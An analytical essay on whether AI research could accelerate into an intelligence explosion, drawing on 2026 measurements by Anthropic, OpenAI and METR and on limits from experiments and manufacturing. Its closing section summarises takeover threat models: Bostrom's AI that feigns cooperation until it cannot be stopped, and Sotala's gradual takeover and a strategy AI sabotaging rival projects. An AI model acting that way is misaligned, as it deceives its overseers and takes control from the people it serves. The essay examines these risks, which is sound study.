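AI companies have added computers as well as people. An estimate that compares software progress with staff numbers alone may attribute to the staff gains that also needed the extra computers. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would supply more researchers but no more chips, so each would get a shrinking share of the computing time for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is near zero, adding researchers without adding computers is like hiring more bus drivers without getting more buses. If σ is well above one, more thinking can make up for most of the experiments that researchers lack the computing power to run.

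Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the main version, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The other version accounts for the fact that full-size experiments need more computation as the largest models grow. A company with ten times the computing power may therefore be able to run no more full-size experiments than before. In this version, thinking can barely substitute for computing power (σ is about zero), so extra researchers achieve little without extra computers.

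The disagreement depends on whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers can run thousands of tests with little compute, and more efficient software further reduces the compute needed for each experiment on a model of a given ability. If the value of an improvement can be seen only at full size, the number of chips limits how many ideas anyone can try. Whitfill and Wu warned that their data on research computing and wages were poor, so their estimates cannot settle the disagreement.

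### Doing more of the research, and doing it more cheaply

Another weakness of the basic model of returns is that it treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. In his model AI has to improve in two ways for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware:

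- It has to take over more of the tasks. Otherwise the work left to people holds everything up, just as physical work would hold up a very fast mind.
- It has to do each task with less computation. Otherwise the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and every newly automated task only spreads them more thinly.

To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

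This first requirement looks easy to meet, since his central estimate of the return is 3.45 and anything above 1 is enough. The return on cheaper work, shown in the table, is 1.07, which is barely enough. When he drew the uncertain quantities at random 200,000 times, AI met both requirements in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. His firmer result is that the cost of the work is the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

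The model leaves out any shortage of computers for experiments or training, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's objection. It also assumes that an AI that can do some tasks of a given length can do every kind of task of that length. But an AI that can program for a week may still be bad at deciding which experiment is worth running, even though a person may need only an hour to decide.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

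AI companies began to publish measurements of their own research in 2026. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic said its Claude models had written 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. That figure is hard to interpret, because a company can produce far more code without making better AI.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers more of the work. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

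Even if Claude did that quarter of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other three quarters, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the tasks they still lead. This is consistent with Anthropic's report in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its overall pace.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents that fail about two-thirds of the longer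 tasks still need close supervision. Agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value these agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described a chart in the company's September report that showed the same figure near zero in February. But spending measures how much people use the agents, and it is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes.

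A better clue comes from asking researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. If output is proportional to team size, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Large teams usually waste some effort, so the real gain may be smaller.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

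The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November. Investigators had eleven weeks of access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed about fifteen staff.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the investigators. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and attributed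 about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

This result came less than two months after Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's estimates had been climbing, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for one autumn model to 1.7 for another. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The evidence for acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few recent models at one company.

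METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Salvaggio is more suspicious, and points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public.

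In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure. They thought it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, as it had with an earlier staff survey, which it criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions in a review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026. The twelvefold and twofold figures can both be honest estimates, because a programmer who writes code twelve times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for training runs, and a company does not need twelve times as much code.

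People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. At present, it is arguably a company whose thousands of employees use its AI products.

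METR nevertheless took the trend seriously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

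### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A twofold acceleration does not show that r is above 1. If AI assistants do as much research as the existing staff, research effort doubles, and so does the speed of progress, whatever r is. If r is 0.7 and the company adds no more people or chips, progress then begins to slow. Anthropic has continued to add both. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but that computing power was still growing at its earlier pace. Observing r directly would require seeing progress speed up while the numbers of people and chips stayed the same.

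Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out what would happen in that case. They follow one loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the effects at each step. If 1 per cent better algorithms made AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that gain in capability helped AI find improvements 0.4 per cent faster, one trip round the loop would pass on 40 per cent of the original gain. They add to this the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which can help or hinder.

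They calculate that progress on the Epoch index would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent. At that rate, a model ten points better would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to quadruple. They call the calculation rough and see signs that the gain per point is rising. METR distrusts this kind of self-reported evidence. Two of the nine authors, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a METR research note (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

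The loop could also weaken if AI agents can make only the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and people then pick the rest at their usual pace. Progress would speed up and then return to its earlier rate, unless the agent also became able to make harder improvements.

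METR tested whether AI models could speed up the training of a small language model. It used a public contest in which programmers compete to train the model in as little time as possible. With 82 improvements, they have made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated from interviews that people now need about sixteen hours of work to cut the training time by another one per cent, and that they spend most of those hours on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models the contest's program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI models made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been found, but a takeoff requires AI to keep finding improvements after that point.

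*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a review of published work on self-improving programs, found no study that established that self-improvement reliably speeds itself up. It did find systems that keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. Eurisko had done something similar in the early 1980s.

METR's investigators looked for obstacles at Anthropic and saw no significant shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would halt progress over the next twelve months. They changed their minds several times, though, and were not confident. Their finding is evidence against an early stall, but weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, because a company that keeps buying chips may never notice the shortage that would appear if it stopped buying them.

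Self-sustaining acceleration might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from broad ones that matter elsewhere in the economy. An AI could become very good at improving test scores but remain ordinary at chemistry. The 2001 scenario requires broad abilities, because its AI goes on to design molecular machines.

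### How far this is from weeks or hours

All the measurements from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR concern faster progress over months and years. None shows an AI going from human ability to superintelligence in weeks, let alone hours. The estimates of r are relevant to whether this could happen, but only when combined with the process's starting speed.

Software efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months. This estimate follows from Tadepalli's growth rate, and also from Cunningham and colleagues' report that the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The table uses the simple model to show how many times faster than nine months the first doubling would have to be for the whole series of doublings to fit into a given time.

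| Length of the whole series | Starting speed-up if r is 1.2 | If r is 2 | If r is 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| Four weeks | 90 times | 33 times | 25 times |
| One day | 2,500 times | 940 times | 700 times |

If returns are high, a takeoff within a year needs only a modest initial speedup in research. METR's twofold acceleration is about that large, although it measures gains on an index while the numbers of people and chips are still growing. A four-week takeoff needs research to go at least 25 times as fast on the day AI takes it over, even with returns near the top of the published range. A one-day takeoff would need research to go hundreds of times as fast. AI that replaced every researcher might provide a large jump in speed, because companies could run many copies at high speed. Whitfill and Wu got two different answers on whether experiments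 could keep up.

Training time is another obstacle to a takeoff in hours. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every month or two. But if a training run takes sixty days and software becomes a hundred times as efficient, a company can train a model of the same ability in about fourteen hours. The last stages of a takeoff could therefore be very fast even if the first ones happened at roughly today's pace.

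Forecasters who expect acceleration soon mostly think in these terms. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly complete automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend is a weak basis for such dates because it starts near zero and has run for six months. The last tasks to be automated may also be much harder than the first.

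*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that extreme scenarios, such as an intelligence explosion, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence is too thin for forecasting. Most of that evidence becomes public only when companies choose to release it.

AI researchers were already divided before the results of 2026. In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences about a version of the argument: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half the respondents thought this argument was at least as likely to be right as wrong. Someone could agree with it and still consider a takeoff in weeks absurd, since the question allowed five years for the acceleration alone.

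## How far can intelligence replace experiments and factories?

Suppose AI research accelerates as sharply as Yudkowsky expected, and within a week a company's data centre is running a superintelligence. The company would still have only the laboratories and factories it had before. In the early argument, the AI then goes from a design to working nanotechnology in days. Whether this is possible depends on how far thinking can replace laboratory work.

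### Fifty rounds in the laboratory

Engineers usually develop a new technology in rounds. They design something, make it, measure what it does and use the result to improve the design. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds, each with three days of laboratory work. If people also spend four days thinking before each test, the project takes 350 days. An AI that needs no time to think still takes

50 × 3 = 150 days,

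or about five months. It finishes 2.3 times as fast as the people, and thinking even faster would not help. But the AI could use the waiting time to study each result more closely and get by with fewer rounds.

How much it could save depends on why the project needs 50. Suppose there are ten stages, each building on the last, and any one design has a one in five chance of working. Researchers who test one design at a time need five attempts per stage on average. If the AI tests 20 designs at once, the chance that at least one works is

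1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99,

so it usually needs only one round per stage.

| How the AI works | Rounds needed | Laboratory time |
|---|---|---|
| One design at a time | 50 | 5 months |
| Three designs at a time | About 20 | 2 months |
| Twenty designs at a time | About 10 | 1 month |
| A thousand designs at a time | 10 | 1 month |
| Twenty at a time, with tests that take half a day | About 10 | 5 days |
| Twenty at a time, with only two stages | About 2 | 6 days |

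Parallel testing cuts the project from five months to one but can't shorten it further, because each stage can start only after the previous one ends. To finish in the week Yudkowsky imagined, the AI must also find much quicker tests or work out most of the stages in advance.

### Learning more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could do both. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the supplement to their book, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

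But they argue that a researcher can sometimes think harder instead of running a test. Existing observations may already contain the answer. A simulation may be good enough, as when engineers train an AI to control robots without using a real one. The AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in place of a slow, reliable one, or test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards. It could order one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, so the laboratory would handle one order instead of dozens.

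They also suggest building something that works whichever theory is true, and mention that early GPS satellites could keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This is practical when there are only two possibilities, but a design that depends on ten unknown facts, each with two possible answers, would have to work for all 1,024 combinations.

The Human Genome Project is their example of people removing a bottleneck. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years, but it finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. These clearly sped up the work greatly, but researchers had spent about eleven years getting to that point, and the whole project took only 13 per cent less time than planned. A superintelligence might have invented the methods much sooner, but it would still have had to build and test the equipment.

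Einstein's theory of gravity is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. During a 1919 eclipse, astronomers tested its prediction that the sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say this test took eight years to arrive, presumably counting from Einstein's first prediction in 1911. They argue that the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. They could have added that the 1911 prediction was only half the correct amount, and that Einstein fixed it in 1915 by improving the theory, before anyone had measured the bending. Still, he could check his work against Mercury only because generations of astronomers had recorded the planet's position.

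Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people plan more carefully when experiments are expensive. Programmers release software that half works and fix it later, while engineers spend years getting a space probe right before launch. A fast-thinking AI would plan every experiment as carefully as a space probe. But engineers can plan a probe this way because they know the laws of motion and have tested its parts on the ground. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to build with single molecules, so the AI would first have to acquire it.

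### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast slower change in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

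Amodei suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task benefits from extra intelligence if everything else stays the same. Extra intelligence helps little when a project is waiting for something else. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, so a cleverer physicist might be no better at choosing among them.

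Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny errors in measurement soon ruin a prediction. If the error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by only three days. An AI that could not predict how a molecular machine would behave would have to build it and test it.

Amodei was nevertheless very optimistic about biology. He thought perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool, accounts for more than half the progress in the field. A small number of scientists make a large share of these discoveries, which suggests talent matters more than the number of experiments. Scientists also often miss discoveries within reach. They knew of the bacterial DNA repeats called CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool.

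He therefore guessed that AI could make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He was open to 1,000 years' progress in that time, but very doubtful about 100 years' progress in one year. These views are consistent because AI could run thousands of projects at once without shortening any single chain of experiments. Over ten years the projects could add up to an enormous amount of progress, but no project that needs three years of successive experiments would finish in the first year.

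*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, also predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It predicts the biggest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Molecular nanotechnology could fall into either group. Simulation may be enough for much of the design work, but in the diamond experiments at Nottingham, researchers had trouble with the microscope before they could test the chemistry.

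Amodei says his figures are guesses, and they concern medicine done lawfully. Some of the delay comes from clinical trials, and he wrote that an AI with bad aims would not respect such limits. Such an AI might move faster than his forecast by ignoring safety rules, but that would not make cells divide faster. A tenfold acceleration would also be too slow for the 2001 scenario, since it would cut titotal's estimate for nanofactories from at least sixty years to at least six.

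Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that intelligence can get around many of these obstacles. He expects the obstacles to hold AI back a lot at first and then gradually less, while they expect a superintelligence to get past most of them quickly.

### What AlphaFold drew on

Yudkowsky's protein route partly tests this disagreement. In his 2008 chapter, a superhuman AI's first task was to work out how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program specialised for that task, did a large part of it in 2020.

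For fifty years scientists had tried to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public. The organisers choose proteins that are harder than average to predict, and teams have three weeks to send in their predictions.

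*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of about 0.1 nanometres in the predicted position of a protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 0.14 nanometres). The next best method had an error of 0.28 nanometres. In most cases AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. On a larger set of newly measured proteins, its median error was 0.15 nanometres. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

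AlphaFold got these answers by comparing related proteins from many species and using what it had learned from measured shapes, rather than by calculating the forces between atoms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the comparisons give clues about which parts are close together. According to *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the field, researchers were turning to this evolutionary evidence by around 2010, as it became clear that methods based only on physics would not be accurate enough.

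Laboratories had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins by then, and each had taken months or years of work. Researchers had to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find the right conditions and collect good data, and they could fail at any step. If each protein took one researcher six months, the total would be 50,000 years of labour. Even so, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the public database, and that many of these entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

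Yudkowsky and Soares are right that existing data may contain far more than people have noticed, since AlphaFold's designers used measurements that mostly came from other people's projects. But AlphaFold needed those measurements, and no similar collection describes how reactive molecules behave when a machine presses them onto a surface. Experimenters have carried out only a few such reactions. An AI designing assemblers would have to rely on physics, which was not enough for proteins, or collect its own data. A superintelligence might do much better with the physics than people did, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence that it would.

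AlphaFold also solved only one part of the folding problem. It predicts a protein's final shape but does not show how the chain folds into it. For one protein in the contest, it correctly placed the atoms around a zinc ion without predicting the ion itself. Yudkowsky's AI would also have to start from a job and find a protein that would do it, then make many such proteins work together.

### Designing new proteins

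Researchers have since made rapid progress in designing proteins. BindCraft, a free program described in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. In the same year, the American company Chai Discovery reported using its Chai-2 model to design antibodies for 52 targets, testing at most 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their targets. The company said it went from designs to test results in less than two weeks.

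These success rates are remarkable by the standards of 2008, but testing many designs in parallel can still help less than they suggest. If every antibody design had an independent 16 per cent chance of working, 20 designs would produce at least one success for 97 per cent of the targets. Chai Discovery reported success for only half of the targets. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, so designs for the same target tended to fail together. A chain of ten stages would stop at the first stage where all the designs failed, until the AI learned why.

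People still do much of the work on each design. They order its DNA, put it into cells or another system that makes proteins, purify the product and measure whether it binds. At two weeks a round, ten successive stages would take nearly five months even if each succeeded on the first attempt. Laboratories could shorten the rounds, especially for an AI willing to pay for speed, but cells and chemical reactions would still need time.

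Binding is also one of the easier functions to design, because the protein only has to fit its target and stay there. An assembler would have to move and release molecules as well, so we can't use the success rates for binding to estimate how many attempts designing one would take.

### Automated laboratories

Automation can shorten each round by removing the wait for people. The best known example is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and software then chooses the next recipe. In 2023 the Berkeley team reported that A-Lab had tried about 350 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

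Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton, reanalyzed the published data and concluded that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought the software had analyzed many of the X-ray patterns incorrectly. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than in the materials A-Lab was trying to make. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do.

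The robots ran experiments quickly, so the dispute is about whether the software interpreted the results correctly. An AI that misread a test would start the next stage with the wrong material, and might not discover the mistake until several stages later. A superintelligence would probably read X-ray patterns better than A-Lab did, but better analysis cannot make a furnace heat or cool a sample faster.

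A-Lab also worked with equipment that people had built and knew how to use. An AI developing assemblers would probably need instruments that do not exist yet. If one took three months to build, the project could not finish in a week, however good its robots were.

### The enzyme system found by Claude

Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026 to find out how much AI could speed up discoveries. In September it announced a first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the technical details in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They had Claude agents search 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

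Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, which Anthropic said would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the genes for an enzyme and an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR as a tool, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released.

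Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work, as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's Russian article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he said he had found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and feared that Anthropic had used them for training.

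Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. Both accounts could be true if the Copenhagen group found the system first but did not publish it, and Claude then found it independently. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Amodei also said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, which suggests several groups were close to the same discovery.

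If Anthropic's account is right, the case supports the claim that AI can find important things in existing data. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace experiments. People did all the laboratory work, and although the agents found the system in less than a day, nobody yet knows what it does or whether it can edit genes. Finding out will take further experiments.

### From a sample to an industry

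Critics of the protein route have also objected that a laboratory would send the AI only a tiny amount of protein, far too little to build weapons or factories. The amount matters less if the AI is trying to make a self-copying machine. A milligram of a medium-sized protein contains about 20 million billion molecules, and in principle one working copier is enough to start with. The objection is stronger if the AI never gets a machine to copy itself, because somebody would then have to build and supply a large plant to make useful amounts of anything.

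Machines that copy themselves would also still need raw materials. A litre of seawater contains about three micrograms of uranium, and less than one per cent of that is the kind used in bombs. To collect enough for one bomb with a 50-kilogram core, the machines would have to extract all the uranium from nearly two cubic kilometres of seawater. Even machines that could multiply quickly in a bottle of nutrients would need a great deal of time and energy to do this.

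An AI without molecular machines could expand with ordinary robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described how in a 2025 essay, "The Industrial Explosion". AI would first direct human workers, which they thought could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimated that the robots and factories could double about once a year with existing technology. They thought that machines developed much later, possibly based on nanotechnology, might copy themselves in days or weeks.

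Damon Binder, a physicist who works on biosecurity, reached a similar figure by another method. He used economic tables that show what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) gives his main result as a doubling time of roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions. Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

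Binder also designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and found that it might double in weeks. The table shows how long each kind of growth would take to double twenty times, which multiplies the starting stock by about a million.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and factories with existing technology | 1 year | 20 years |
| Simple solar equipment built by robots | Weeks (say 4) | About 18 months |
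| Advanced self-copying machines | Days or weeks (say 1 week) | About 5 months |
| Fruit flies with unlimited food | Days (say 4) | About 3 months |

With ordinary robots (the first row), an AI would need years of visible construction to build a large industry of its own. An AI that took over existing factories would start with a much larger stock and need fewer doublings, but each doubling would still take about a year until the technology improved.

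Doubling times would probably shorten as the AI gained experience, because manufacturers generally find cheaper methods as they make more of a product. Suppose people would have to build 100 billion robots before they learned how to double the stock every month. A superintelligence that learned ten times as much from each robot would need to build only 10 billion, which would save it just over three doublings.

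Nobody has built the solar equipment or the self-copying machines. Fruit flies double their numbers in days but, like algae, they only make more of themselves.

### The missing estimate for nanotechnology

Forecasters have studied how fast AI might improve much more closely than how fast it could develop specific technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a fast-improving population of superhuman AIs would probably have molecular nanotechnology, or something equally extraordinary, within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that automated research could make AI much better very quickly. But it found hardly anyone who had worked out how long those AIs would need to build something like nanotechnology, and it regards growth rates in biology as weak evidence on that question.

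The article proposes combining Drexler's exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would define one technology precisely, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time needed. The researcher could assume that the AIs are only as good as the best human experts. If a billion such AIs could develop assemblers in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, the exercise would at least identify what a superintelligence would have to do better.

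Epoch AI defends the method with examples such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space. He was right, but the first rocket to get there flew 41 years later. Engineers with more money and better tools might have done it much sooner, but they could not have used his equation to predict how many engines would fail during development.

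## Does losing control require nanotechnology?

If assemblers are decades away even for a superintelligence, the fourth step of the early argument fails in its original form, because the AI has no fast way to build its own machines. Later writers looked for ways an AI could escape correction using things that already exist, such as computer networks, companies, governments and ordinary robots. Some also dropped the assumption of a fast takeoff.

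### Bostrom's list of means

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how an AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world completely. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six abilities that would help: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and making money. Inventing nanotechnology falls under only one of these, technology research. Bostrom counts any of the six as a "superpower" only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so an AI that is just better than any human hacker does not qualify.

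Bostrom repeated Yudkowsky's protein route as an example, but he also described an AI that hijacks political processes, manipulates financial markets or takes over existing weapons. Such an AI would not need to invent anything physical. He thought these methods might be slower than building molecular machines.

Bostrom's takeover scenario starts with a seed AI that becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom believed he could predict the general result "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt". Similarly, anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. But a grandmaster who starts with only a king cannot win. Bostrom's prediction therefore needs some reason to think that the AI starts with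 enough resources to take over, or can get them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence always brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be far more intelligent than people without controlling them, just as an elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't control it.

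Members of the reading group also discussed an AI that acquires a large part of the world's wealth by trading shares. One member replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. Money and contracts give an AI power only while people honour them, so a rich AI still has to turn its wealth into something people cannot cancel.

### Many combinations instead of one story

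Critics of the early scenario often said that it needed too many things to go exactly right. Kaj Sotala, who studied AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, thought this was a fair criticism of any single scenario but not of the general worry. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) described four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, including by gradually taking over more of the economy. He noted that the four could combine, since an AI that had slowly become powerful might later find a way to improve itself rapidly.

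In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) argued that an AI does not have to be superintelligent in every field to be dangerous. It needs only "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, at a level that the defences of the time cannot handle. His definition of disaster also included a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, which an AI could cause with only a "major strategic advantage", even if it could never rule the world.

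The AI may not have to escape, either. A company might release it to make money, or give it control of the business because competitors had done the same. It might officially remain an adviser, but give such good advice that no manager dares to ignore it.

Sotala gave four examples of how these possibilities might combine. One is the classic takeover by a single self-improving AI. The other three need neither a fast takeoff nor a new physical technology:

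- In the gradual takeover, companies and governments hand one function after another to AIs. People know this is risky, but by then too much depends on the AIs to take the functions back.
- In the wars of the desperate AIs, several weak AIs attack early because each fears that a stronger one will act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.
- In the last example, a company follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop. Meanwhile, code the AI has written sabotages rival projects.

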